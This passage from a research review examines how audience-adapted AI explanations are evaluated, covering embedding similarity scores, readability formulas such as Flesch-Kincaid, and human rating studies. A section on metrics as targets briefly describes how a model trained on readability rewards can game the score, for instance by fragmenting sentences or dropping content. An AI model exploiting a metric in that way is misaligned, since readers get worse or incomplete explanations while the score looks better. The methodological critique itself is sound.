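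The embedding model probably didn't process all of GPT-4's text. By default it cuts off everything after the first 256 word pieces (words or parts of words), as luciancap001 points out in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a discussion on the model's download page. Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers, the software library that Qiu and colleagues used, replied that longer inputs had given worse results. The limit is roughly 200 words, less than half of an average GPT-4 explanation. GPT-4's explanation for students made seven points, and the cut would probably have removed the last three: data for teachers, reaching large numbers of students, and skills for future jobs. The first two of these have little to do with what an individual student wants, so the score may not reflect the parts that suited students least.

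Foland's experiments suggest roughly how much the remaining difference in length matters. When a language model summarized texts and then summarized the summaries, similarity to the original fell by about 14% each time the length halved. At that rate, a 29.5-word summary would have a similarity of about 0.72 to a text of 137.6 words, but only 0.66 to one of 200 words. These numbers are only a rough guide because the references are not summaries of the models' answers. But they suggest that GPT-3.5 would have an advantage over both newer models even if all three had adapted their explanations equally well.

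A lower similarity can also worsen the matching score. If length reduced each similarity in the earlier example by a fifth, the score would rise from 1.020 to 1.036. That increase is almost as large as the difference between naming the desired feature alone and naming it with the audience.

It is less clear whether length matters in itself or only because longer texts say more. Foland found no strong sign that this embedding model encodes length directly, so extra content is the likelier cause. Other embedding models differ in how much their similarity scores change with length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured how similar they were to each other. Increasing the length from 10 words to 150 raised the average similarity from 0.452 to 0.612 with one model, while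 with another it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. They did not test the model that Qiu and colleagues used.

Giving every model the same word limit would have removed most of the problem. Fichtel and colleagues set a 200-word limit in their steering experiments. Without a limit, the low scores show that GPT-4 wrote differently from the researchers, who preferred a sentence or two. Students might also have preferred short explanations, but nobody asked them, and the prompts didn't tell GPT-4 to be brief. Judges who rate explanations directly can have the opposite bias and favor long ones.

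### One reference for many good answers

A single reference can also fail when lengths are similar, because there is usually more than one good answer. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives an example from research on conversation, in which a customer asks for the check and the system replies that it will grab it and be right back. Human raters gave this reply full marks, but it scored only 0.03 on BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs, because the sole reference was a waiter asking how everything was. With four more references, such as "here is the check", it scored 0.33.

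Embeddings should handle differences in wording better than BLEU does, and *References Matter* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It used three collections in which several people had summarized the same documents. The researchers repeatedly picked references at random and ranked summarization systems by their scores. With one reference per document, rankings from word-overlap measures often changed with the choice of reference, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. Rankings from measures designed to capture meaning were more stable.

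A stable ranking can still be wrong. In the same study, three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries by people and by four language models without knowing which were which. The models' summaries typically got higher ratings than the human ones. For example, Claude 3.5's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.54 for the human ones. If a model can write better than the person who wrote the reference, a score based on resemblance to that reference will penalize some of the model's improvements. The automatic scores had little or no correlation with the students' ratings of the models' summaries.

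Older evidence on explanations is similar. *e-ViL* (2021) collected human ratings for 3,566 explanations that models had written for their answers about images, and compared the ratings with reference-based scores. The highest correlation between any of these scores and the ratings was 0.293. Qiu and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their matching score has no equivalent figure.

More references would help. In the conversation study, agreement with human judgment rose sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. For Situation-Based Explanation, eight references per audience would mean 2,400 texts instead of 300. It would be less work to have a language model reword the existing references. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) found that this improved agreement with human ratings of translations and summaries. But rewording doesn't add new content. GPT-4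 wrote that educational technology gives immediate feedback, which a student might find more useful than the reference's point that it is enjoyable. GPT-4 would get no credit for the point about feedback even if the reference were reworded a dozen times.

Another problem with the references is that the research team wrote them, though the paper calls them "expert-annotated" when it defines the matching score. The team decided what students, teachers and parents want to know and wrote explanations to match, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers' picture of each audience. More texts from the same people would not fix this. Teachers could write, or at least choose, the references for teachers. A teacher who thinks automating tasks is the least interesting thing about educational technology might choose very different ones.

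Finally, these scores may miss adaptations that change the wording but not the content. According to *PREF* (2025), even scores that compare meanings, such as BERTScore, are insensitive to who an answer is for. The matching score partly avoids this by comparing references for different audiences, but it only detects differences that the embeddings capture. It works for educational technology because the three references are about different things. The references could instead be a child's, a parent's and a doctor's version of the same facts about antibiotics, close enough to count as paraphrases. In that case, their pairwise similarities would be about 0.9, and an exact copy of the child's version would score 1.033, which is worse than the 1.021 that models got when given only the audience and the desired feature.

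## Readability formulas and other measures of the text

A child's and a doctor's explanation of antibiotics may contain the same facts and differ mainly in their words and sentences. Readability formulas measure this kind of difference. They estimate how hard a text is to read from features that a computer can count, so they need neither a reference explanation nor a human judge. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which dates from a 1975 study for the US Navy:

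grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The result is an American school grade level. A text that scores 6 should suit a sixth-grader, who is 11 or 12 years old.

### What the formula counts

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) give two explanations of why the sky is blue. They suggest that a high-school student might understand the first more easily and that a physics graduate might prefer the second. The third sentence in the table comes from university algebra.

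| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules" | 7 | 11 | 5.7 |
| "Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength" | 11 | 21 | 11.2 |
| "If a ring is not zero, it has a prime ideal" | 11 | 14 | 3.7 |

For the first sentence, the calculation is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 11/7 − 15.59, or about 5.7. The formula puts the two answers about the sky in the right order, but it also rates the algebra as the easiest of the three. A fourth-grader could probably read the algebra sentence aloud, but understanding it requires knowing that a ring is a collection of things that can be added and multiplied, and that a prime ideal is a special kind of subset of it. The formula doesn't account for what words mean, whether the reader knows them, or what order they come in, so the algebra sentence would still score 3.7 with its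 words reversed.

Scores for short texts are also unstable. Counting "ideal" as two syllables instead of three lowers the algebra sentence's grade to 2.6. Such differences average out in longer texts, but *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (Ehara, 2026) shows that the grade still depends heavily on vocabulary. The proof treats a text as words drawn at random from a mixture of topics, each with its own vocabulary and rate of sentence endings. As the text gets longer, its grade approaches a value that depends only on the mixture's overall rate of sentence endings and average number of syllables per word.

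Real documents show a similar pattern. In two large collections of English writing, the vocabulary in one half of a document predicted the grade of the other half, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.88. A low grade can therefore come from the subject as well as from an effort to write simply. Ehara points out that the correlations don't prove the formula wrong, because some vocabularies really are harder.

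### Early models and fixed ranges

In *Know Your Audience*, Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) tested whether models adapt their answers to the reader. They put 100 science questions to four models, with prompts such as "Answer this question for an 11-year-old", and scored the answers with Flesch Reading Ease. This formula combines the same two ratios with different weights, so that easier texts score higher. A score of 90 to 100 corresponds to fifth grade, 60 to 70 to eighth and ninth grade, 30 to 50 to college, and below 30 to college graduates.

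ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.3 for 11-year-olds and 17.5 for readers aged 22 to 23. GPT-3 adapted a little, from 41.9 for the youngest readers to 32.8 for the oldest, but even 41.9 is at college level. Flan-T5 and T0, two open models, mostly replied in one short sentence and showed no steady trend with age. Only about 15 percent of each model's answers fell within the range recommended for the reader named in the prompt. All of ChatGPT's answers for readers aged 22 to 23 were in range, but none of those for younger readers were. Rooein and colleagues concluded that each model had a set range that prompting hardly changed.

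The researchers also trained a classifier to guess the audience from the answer, to check whether the formula had missed real differences. It failed on ages and school grades, but they report a score of 0.95 out of 1 for telling answers for children from answers for adults. That figure is suspicious, so it may not show that the models adapted in ways the formula doesn't measure. The answers came from 21 kinds of prompt, and if the researchers compared one kind with the other 20, a classifier that always gave the more common label would also score about 0.95. The score was almost exactly 0.95 for all four models, including the two whose answers averaged about a dozen words.

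Newer models respond to a requested reading level, but not accurately. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models from 2023 to 2025 to answer 533 health questions at Flesch-Kincaid grade 6. The average grade of the answers varied by question type, from 3.1 to 4.7 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 4.3 to 5.6 for GPT-4o, and 7.7 to 9.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a further test, four models were asked to write at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. Their texts became harder as the requested grade rose, but fell further below it at the higher levels. *EduAdapt* (2025), a set of nearly 48,000 questions and answers for grades 1 to 12, found that open models adjusted inconsistently from grade to grade.

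### Thirteen thousand "why" questions

Joshi and colleagues built a much larger test specifically for explanations. They started with 50 questions from earlier research, such as "Why are eggs egg-shaped?", and had GPT-4 write more like them. They then spent about 12 hours removing duplicates and unusable questions by hand from the resulting 30,671. Three crowd workers judged each remaining question, and it stayed only if all three said they could answer it with some outside help. This step removed "Why do carbon atoms form four bonds in organic chemistry?", for example. The final set has 13,392 questions, with 6,217 on science and technology and 7,175 on subjects such as law, culture and history.

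Four models explained the answers for adults whose highest completed level of schooling was elementary school, high school or graduate school. The prompts also differ in the purpose they give the reader, if any. The graduate reader has a PhD in the subject and may use the explanation to check information or teach a class. The high-school reader is a curious layperson. The elementary prompt gives no reason for asking. Differences between the texts may therefore reflect the reader's purpose as well as their education.

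The table shows average results. Reading ease is the Flesch score, on which lower numbers mean harder texts.

| Measure | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, GPT-4 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words per sentence, GPT-4 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common, GPT-4 | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Mechanistic explanations, GPT-4 | 55% | 57% | 64% |
| Reading ease, GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
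| Reading ease, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Reading ease, Qwen2.5-14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
| Reading ease, DeepSeek R1 (8B version) | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

A mechanistic explanation describes how something comes about (plants shed pollen because the tips of their anthers dry out), while a functional one gives its purpose (plants shed pollen because doing so lets them reproduce). Earlier studies found that young children often accept functional explanations, so a shift towards mechanisms at higher levels makes sense. For GPT-4, most of the shift came from questions outside science, where the share of mechanistic explanations rose from 26 to 38 percent. On science questions, the share was already 88 percent at the elementary level. These shares are approximate because a small language model classified the explanations.

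GPT-4 therefore adapted its explanations in several ways, but converting the reading-ease scores to school grades makes the adaptation look much weaker. The average elementary explanation falls in the band for grades 10 to 12, and the high-school and graduate averages both fall in the college band. Joshi and colleagues call this "interpretation collapse" and conclude that the explanations are not meaningfully different. That seems right for the DeepSeek model, whose scores hardly change. For the other models, the conclusion depends partly on how wide the bands are. The college band covers 20 points, so GPT-4's high-school and graduate averages get the same label even though they differ by 11 points.

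The subject also affects the scores, as Ehara's analysis would suggest. GPT-4's elementary explanations averaged 60.6 on science questions but 47.9 on the rest, which is harder than its high-school explanations of science (53.3). Neighbouring levels of education differed by 7 to 11 points, while the two groups of subjects differed by 13 to 15 at every level, perhaps because words like "community" and "tradition" are longer than "light" and "heat". Still, the formula would probably rate GPT-4's elementary explanation of why countries have flags as college reading.

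### What people go by

Joshi and colleagues also ran two studies with human participants. In one, people read GPT-4's explanations without knowing which level the prompt specified, chose a level for each and gave their reasons. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons for 90 of these explanations, 30 at each level.

Wording was by far the most common reason people gave, coming up for 72 of the 90 explanations. They mentioned scientific terms, or said that a word like "adherence" was too advanced for elementary school. This partly supports the formulas, since technical words are often long. Other reasons had less to do with what the formulas count. For 25 of the 60 explanations at the two higher levels, people said the content belonged to a particular stage of education, for instance because it would come up in college chemistry. They rarely said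 this about elementary explanations, where they more often pointed to examples and analogies.

Belem and colleagues then measured how well readability formulas and simple counts track the level of a text. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a measure orders the texts as the levels do and 0 means it is unrelated to the levels. People chose the levels in the first two rows.

| Texts | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Number of words |
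|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's *ELI-WHY* explanations | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| *ELI-WHY* explanations that people compiled from the web | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| School science materials for grades 1 to 12 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Summaries of scientific papers at three levels | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For GPT-4's explanations, word count works better than the Flesch-Kincaid formula. GPT-4 wrote more for more educated readers, and people tended to assign longer texts to higher levels. They may have used length as a cue without mentioning it, or the longer texts may have contained more advanced material. Length was a much weaker guide for the explanations that people compiled, and the formula did best on those. Validating a formula on human writing therefore doesn't show that it works equally well on a model's. Language models acting as judges had higher correlations than Flesch-Kincaid on all four sets of texts.

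Flesch-Kincaid's low correlation with human ratings of scientific summaries is a particular problem because researchers who simplify science rely heavily on the formula. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, reviewed 18 papers on plain-language summaries and found that Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular readability measure. Across 60 summaries, its correlation with people's ratings of reading ease was only 0.16. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37.

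Readability formulas can rate a text as difficult even when people find it easy to read. People gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most formulas put it at college level or above. The disease's long, unfamiliar name makes the formulas rate the text as harder. The summary explains that it is "a very serious lung disease", but no formula takes definitions into account.

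### Sorting training data by formula

Formulas are still useful when researchers need to sort more texts than people could read. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) used seven formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, Flesch Reading Ease and Dale-Chall, to train models for six levels: grades 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–9, 10–12, and college or adult.

Each formula assigns a text to one of the six levels. The formulas fall into three groups. One group checks words against lists of familiar words, another uses average word and sentence length, and the last counts easy and hard words by their syllables. Each group's level is the lowest that any of its formulas gave, and the text gets the median of the three group levels. For example, a text with group levels of grades 3–4, 5–6 and 7–9 would be placed in grades 5–6.

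Voting reduces the influence of any one formula's quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that the formulas share. The Coleman-Liau index, another of the seven, counts letters instead of syllables, and it gives the algebra sentence a grade of −1.4. A list of familiar words wouldn't help much either, because "ring" is a familiar word.

To create the training data, the researchers had several models write questions in 54 subjects. Llama 3.1 70B then answered each question under 54 prompts, which combined six school levels with nine limits on sentence length, from 4 words to 20. No prompt reliably produced answers at the intended level, so the researchers sorted each answer by the level calculated by the formulas. They used the resulting pairs of questions and answers, about 1.29 million in total, to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, separately for each level.

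The table shows how often the answers landed at the intended level, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Intended level | GPT-4o mini with a prompt | Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–2 | 2% | 59% |
| Grades 3–4 | 10% | 71% |
| Grades 5–6 | 34% | 61% |
| Grades 7–9 | 55% | 63% |
| Grades 10–12 | 36% | 61% |
| College or adult | 19% | 54% |

The average rose from 26 to 62 percent, with the largest gains for the youngest readers. But the same voting method sorted the training data and scored the results. Oh and colleagues found similar improvements when they checked the answers with an eighth formula, the Automated Readability Index, though it is hardly an independent test because it uses letters per word and words per sentence.

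A survey of 108 adults gives better evidence. Each participant saw answers to the same question from all six models and matched them to the six levels. Their order agreed well with the intended one (rank correlation 0.76). The models evidently write at levels that people can tell apart, but the simplest of six answers isn't necessarily suitable for a six-year-old, and no children took part. One participant thought an answer about the "LLC sublayer", a part of computer networking, was clear but gave it the lowest mark for comprehensibility because young children would struggle with the concept. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully address conceptual difficulty.

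They also report that the fine-tuned models stayed accurate, but neither of their tests shows that the simplified explanations are true. In one test, the models answered multiple-choice science questions about as well as before fine-tuning. In the other, survey participants gave high marks for what the paper describes as accuracy, but they were rating whether the answer addressed the question, which a false answer can also do.

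### When the measure becomes the target

A model trained to improve a score may learn changes that improve it without helping the reader, and readability formulas are easy to exploit in this way. Chopping the physics graduate's sentence into "Selective scattering is proportional. To the inverse fourth power. Of wavelength." lowers its grade from 11.2 to 8.4 but makes it worse. *Classroom AI* left less opportunity for such tricks because it trained its models to imitate complete answers that another model had written for readers, and used the formulas only to assign each answer to a level.

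Some tests also use a formula as though easier text were always better. *StabilityBench* (2026), which measures how models' answers change under different conditions, scores readability as the average of three parts: shortness, reading ease and grade. The grade part is 1 minus the Flesch-Kincaid grade divided by 12, with a minimum of 0. On this part, the algebra sentence gets 0.69, the simple sentence about sunlight gets 0.53 and the graduate's sentence gets 0.06. The formula would penalize a model for writing at the level a physicist wants.

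The *REPQA* researchers tested directly what happens when readability becomes the reward. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With π for the Flesch-Kincaid grade and ρ for the share of words that are medical terms, the reward was

r = −(α|π − 6| + βρ + γν)

where ν is 1 for a trivial answer and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ set the weight of each part. The target is grade 6, so the model loses points for writing too simply as well as for writing too hard. The researchers probably included the penalty for trivial answers because an empty sentence can have a perfect grade and no medical terms.

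To check whether the answers kept their content, the researchers had GPT-4o mini use them to answer multiple-choice questions. Training three small models with the more effective of two methods lowered the answers' reading grade level by 41 percent on average and their share of medical terms by 73 percent, but accuracy on the questions often fell.

The results are more mixed when the trained models are compared with the same models given a simple prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell on all four types of question, for example from 73 to 65 percent on requests for advice. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose on all four, from 70 to 75 percent on advice. Qwen had been writing below grade 6 when prompted, and training moved its answers up towards the target. A reward with both a floor and a ceiling can therefore correct oversimplification, at least when the model starts out too simple.

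The reward still doesn't measure whether an answer is complete. When asked about cholesterol drugs, one trained model named statins but merged the other classes, including fibrates and niacin, into a single vague sentence. The text was easier to read, but a patient prescribed fibrates would have learned less from it.

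## Human ratings by outside judges and intended readers

A person reading the shortened answer about cholesterol drugs might notice that it failed patients on fibrates, which no readability formula could detect. Researchers who collect human ratings of adapted explanations ask either outside judges to say whom a text would suit, or intended readers, who belong to the audience, to say whether the text serves them. The two kinds of rating can differ. For example, a teacher may correctly recognize that an explanation was written for physicists even though a physicist would learn nothing from it.

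Joshi and colleagues ran one study with outside judges and one with intended readers. In both, people rated explanations that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote for *ELI-WHY*, the researchers' set of "why" questions. The scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the studies are still the clearest illustration of how much ratings depend on who gives them.

### Guessing whom a text is for

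The first study used 400 questions, each with three explanations by GPT-4, one for adults with an elementary education, one for those with a high-school education and one for those with a graduate education. People recruited online saw a question with one explanation and chose the education level of the reader it suited, without knowing which level the prompt had named. Three people judged each of the 1,200 explanations, and the majority vote decided its perceived level.

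The level participants perceived matched the intended one for about 50 percent of the explanations, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. Participants thought that most of the texts suited high-school readers, whatever level the prompt had specified. They rated GPT-4's elementary explanation of blood types as high-school level because it mentioned molecules and antigens. They gave its graduate explanation of sweating the same rating, although it used words like "homeostasis". They also rated a few explanations as graduate level when the intended level was elementary, or the reverse.

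The definitions of the levels probably explain some of this. Participants read that an elementary education covers material up to fourth grade, and that a high-school education extends to about the second year of university. An explanation for a bright twelve-year-old therefore fell into the same category as one for a college sophomore. GPT-4's prompts contained only short descriptions of the reader, not these definitions.

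Participants may also have judged the question as much as the answer. One placed the graduate explanation of sweating at a lower level partly because the "topic is simple". Joshi and colleagues found that when participants took advanced explanations for elementary ones, the questions were more similar than other questions to those on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 oversimplified because its training data included simple answers to such questions. But people may also think of "Why do carnivorous plants eat insects?" as a child's question and assume that any answer is for children. Hiding the question from some participants would have helped to separate these possibilities.

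The study asked participants to act as educators but didn't require them to be teachers. They needed only a high-school education and a record of activity on the recruitment site, so some may have decided what would suit a PhD holder without having been to university.

### Did the web texts give themselves away?

To check that people could do the task, two of the researchers separately searched the web for explanations at each level for 40 questions, then agreed on which to keep. They took the elementary texts from Explain Like I'm Five, the high-school texts from blogs and pages for general readers, and the graduate texts from journals and research papers. Participants matched 95 of these 120 texts (79 percent) to the intended level, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4's explanations. The margin of error on the 79 percent is about 7 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

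Citations might explain part of it. Before they started, participants read a worked example about the color of the sky that cited a 1953 publication. The instructions classed the example as a graduate text, partly because it referred to research papers. At least one participant seems to have applied this criterion, writing that GPT-4's explanation of sweating had "not enough detail/sources to reach graduate level". A passage from a journal is likely to cite other research, whereas GPT-4's prompt asked only for a concise explanation. Participants had therefore learned from the instructions to look for citations, which the web texts were much more likely to have.

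Joshi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to leave out ornamental words, because they sensibly wanted the three versions to differ in knowledge rather than style. This removed some clues from the elementary explanations, where GPT-4 otherwise tended to add phrases like "playing in the park" and "other kids." The forum posts, however, kept their writers' style.

The researchers could also reject a web text that didn't seem right for its level, while GPT-4 got one attempt. The 79 percent does show that participants could recognize the levels when the differences were plain enough, so carelessness can't be the whole reason for GPT-4's low score. It is weaker evidence that the web texts would serve readers better. A journal's style does suit specialists to some extent, but an explanation could also pass this test just by mentioning the reader's doctorate. Removing the citations and forum chat from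 the web texts before participants saw them would have made the comparison fairer.

### Sorting explanations of a robot team's plan

*Mind the Prompt* used outside judges in a similar way with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model explained plans that assign tasks to teams of robots and people in two scenarios, a construction site and a farm. It wrote for three profiles: AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. Five academics with a background in computer science then sorted all 72 explanations by profile and could answer "unsure".

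They identified the right profile in 49.8 percent of responses for the construction site and 62.4 percent for the farm. The table shows how often they recognized each profile.

| Explanation written for | Construction site | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Domain experts | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-experts | 36.7% | 23.3% |

The three profiles average about 45 percent for the construction site and 57 percent for the farm. The overall figures are somewhat higher, perhaps because they leave out the 11 to 12 percent of responses that were "unsure". The paper concludes that explanations for AI experts were easier to recognize in both scenarios, but its numbers support this only for the farm.

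The judges did worst on the explanations for non-experts, and in the farm scenario they scored below chance. The researchers suggest that these texts still contained technical terms from the planning software, such as "Pareto optimality", which made them look like texts for AI experts. If so, the texts were poorly adapted to non-experts, who would also have had to read those terms.

But the way the researchers produced the explanations made some of the judges' errors almost inevitable. They combined each profile with two levels of detail, two tones and three formats, so half of the explanations for non-experts were prompted to have a precise, technical tone, and half of those for AI experts a casual one. A judge who assigned a technical text written for non-experts to the experts would be marked wrong, even though the text might well have suited experts better. This may be why the share of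 correct answers varied so much, with standard deviations of 36 and 40 percentage points.

These percentages also aren't directly comparable with those for *ELI-WHY*, which count majority votes instead of single responses. Voting can make explanations look easier to recognize than they were for any one judge. For example, if three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right 78 percent of the time.

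### Asking the readers themselves

For their second study, Joshi and colleagues recruited adults who resembled the readers named in the prompts. One group had no formal qualifications and represented people with an elementary education. Another had finished high school or a technical or community college. A third had graduate degrees in psychology. The fourth was meant to represent people with graduate degrees in physics, but its filter accepted any degree in the natural sciences.

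The researchers called an explanation informative if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected it to something they already knew. Each participant started with one of the three versions, chosen at random, and their answers determined what happened next.

| Does it introduce a new concept? | Does it connect to what you know? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | The reader gets the next harder version |
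| Yes | No | The reader gets the next easier version |
| Yes | Yes | The explanation counts as informative |

Suppose a reader wants to know why the sky is blue, and the first version says only that sunlight bounces off bits of air. If they already knew that, they move up a level. If they learn from the next version that air scatters blue light more than red, and can relate this to what they know about waves, the procedure stops there. A reader who finds nothing new even in the graduate version gets no informative explanation.

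Five people from each group answered each of 40 questions, which gave 200 responses per group. The researchers counted how often any of the three versions was informative, and how often the informative version was the one written for the reader's own level. For the physics graduates, the informative version matched their level in only 19 percent of responses, or about 38 of 200.

The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that outside judges had perceived as matching the intended level. Even so, the explanations written for graduates usually failed to give the physics graduates something new that they could connect to what they knew. An outside judge's approval is therefore a poor substitute for asking the reader, at least for expert readers.

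GPT-4's explanations gave new information to the elementary and high-school groups about as often as the web texts did, but less often to the graduates. On average, the web texts were informative 20 percent more often (a relative difference, not percentage points).

Some of the failures with graduates were due to the questions rather than GPT-4. The researchers had removed niche questions from the dataset, leaving ones such as "Why do we have day and night?" A truthful answer of reasonable length is unlikely to teach a physicist a new concept. GPT-4's explanation of sleep for graduates covers memory and the clearing of waste from the brain, but a psychology graduate called it common knowledge.

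A journal article can still surprise such readers, but sometimes it does so by answering a different question from the one asked. According to the passage about the sky in the first study's instructions, when the sun is on the horizon, scattering causes only a third of the blue overhead and absorption by ozone causes the rest. Many physicists wouldn't know this, so the passage could easily count as informative, even though someone who asks why the sky is blue probably means the sky at noon.

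The definition of "informative" also misses some of what explanations are for. One participant with a high-school education read the graduate explanation of day and night and wrote that it helped refine their understanding, though the main concept was familiar. The study counted this explanation as a failure, but it counted GPT-4's elementary explanation of yawning as a success because a participant learned from it that people yawn when slow breathing leaves them with less oxygen. This is an old theory that experiments have failed to support. Readers usually can't tell whether information that is new to them is true.

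The procedure itself lowers the figure for matched explanations. A graduate who starts with the high-school version and finds one new concept in it stops there and never sees the version written for graduates. The result counts as informative but not matched, even if the graduate would have preferred the other version. Readers who move to an easier version have just seen the harder one, so concepts from it may no longer seem new. Giving each person only one version would avoid both problems but require more participants.

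Education is also a rough measure of what people know. The participant who learned about yawning, though in the elementary group, already knew from psychology videos that yawning is related to empathy. Members of this group were adults who had completed at least a thousand earlier tasks on the recruitment site. They were presumably fluent readers, so their answers don't show whether a child could follow the same explanations.

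### Scales, rankings and choices

Participants in both of these studies chose between a few categories, but ratings on a numerical scale are more common. For example, *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (2025) had four physicians score a diagnostic system's explanations for medical soundness, tailoring to the patient's account, and clarity. The averages were 4.3, 4.1 and 4.2. They may be close because the explanations were almost equally good in all three respects, or because people who like a text often give it high marks for everything. No patients rated the tailoring, and a patient might have noticed if an explanation left out the symptom that worried them most.

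Ratings depend on what each person compares the text with. In another part of *Mind the Prompt*, 32 people each read an explanation adapted to their own profile. For the construction site, 19 AI and domain experts received one that the model had written "in high detail", and 12 described it as a summary. For the farm, 13 of the 19 called theirs detailed. The researchers note that it is hard to judge an explanation's length without another to compare it with.

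The same participants then chose the tone, format and level of detail they preferred and read a second explanation written to match. The study measured improvement by comparing ratings of the two explanations, but the questions had changed. Participants first rated how appropriate the tone was, from 1 to 5, and later rated whether it was better, also from 1 to 5. Someone who gave the first text a 4 and then a 3 to indicate that the second was about the same would count as less satisfied. The paper reports more increases than decreases among AI experts and non-experts, but these counts are hard to interpret.

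Ranking avoids differences in how generously people use a scale, because each person only puts the explanations in order. But it discards information about how good the explanations are and how much better one is than another. A reader who would rate three explanations 4.8, 4.7 and 1.5 gives the same ranking as one who would rate them 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, even though the second reader thinks none of them is good.

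In the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, twelve people ranked explanations. The rankings could identify the best of the explanations compared, but not whether it was good enough for someone trying to check a claim. The thesis distinguishes plausibility, whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable, from utility, whether it helps people achieve their goal. A ranking by helpfulness falls somewhere between the two because it records what people expect to help them.

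Showing several versions together makes their differences easier to notice. In a study by Oh and colleagues, adults saw six answers together and matched them to six reading levels. GPT-4's three explanations in *ELI-WHY* become longer and harder as the level rises, so they would probably have done better if participants had seen them side by side. But someone who asks a chatbot a question normally gets one answer, which has to suit them on its own.

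In a pairwise design, people see two explanations and say which they prefer. The design is sensitive to small differences and easy for participants, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With n versions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three versions and 15 for six. Zhu and colleagues used this design to compare readers with and without a time limit, and Malaviya and colleagues used it to compare models.

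The result also depends on what the personalized explanation is compared with. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* asked 54 people to compare an original explanation with an AI-personalized version for each of five medical scenarios. They preferred the AI version in 70 percent of responses and the original in 21 percent, but a plain-language version written for no particular reader might have done just as well against the original.

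The preference for the AI version was strongest for a text about post-COVID symptoms written for an adult (4.30 on a scale where 5 most favors the AI version). It was weakest for texts written for a teenager with migraine (3.41) and a child reading about mental health (3.46). The paper treats the participants as patients, but each of them rated all five scenarios, which were meant for readers of different ages, so every participant was an outside judge of at least some texts. The lower scores might mean that the app writes less well for young people, or that the participants found texts for young people less appealing than texts for themselves.

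### Doctors and people standing in for patients

Doctors and patients often need an explanation of the same diagnosis, so medicine is a good place to look for differences between audiences. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 article on the news site Bioengineer.org, summarizes a study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of the causes and mechanisms behind a diagnosis, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

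A counterfactual explanation describes how a decision would have changed if the facts had been different. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank's system telling a rejected customer, "if you had asked for $2k less, you would have received the loan." A medical example might be that a diagnostic system would not have suggested diabetes if the patient's blood sugar had been normal.

The two groups may differ because they have different purposes. A patient may want to know what to change, which a counterfactual can show. A physician has to decide whether the diagnosis is right, so the chain from cause to symptom is more useful. If so, patients should be less satisfied with counterfactuals about things they can't change, such as their age. This explanation would also fit Leake's argument that an explanation has to serve the reader's goal. But satisfaction ratings alone can't show why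 people were satisfied, and a statistically significant difference can still be small.

The people in the second group were also imagining an illness. This puts them somewhere between outside judges and intended readers, since they reported their own satisfaction but the diagnosis was someone else's. A healthy volunteer may find it interesting that an earlier scan would have changed the result. A patient who has just received that result may find it unbearable, or may want to know only what happens next. The finding is a reason to test different explanations with real patients, but not yet to give patients more counterfactuals.

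A shared professional title can also hide differences between the raters and the intended readers. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians about four ways of explaining a model's predictions for intensive care patients, including explanations written by a language model. Most of the clinicians were nurses, who are intended readers if the system is for nurses, but if it is for physicians, the overall results mostly reflect the wrong profession.

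Intended readers can approve of explanations that don't stop them from trusting wrong answers. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about explanations of diagnoses from medical images. The physicians rated a written report combined with a box drawn on the image highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But when the researchers included false diagnoses, half of the participants trusted them.

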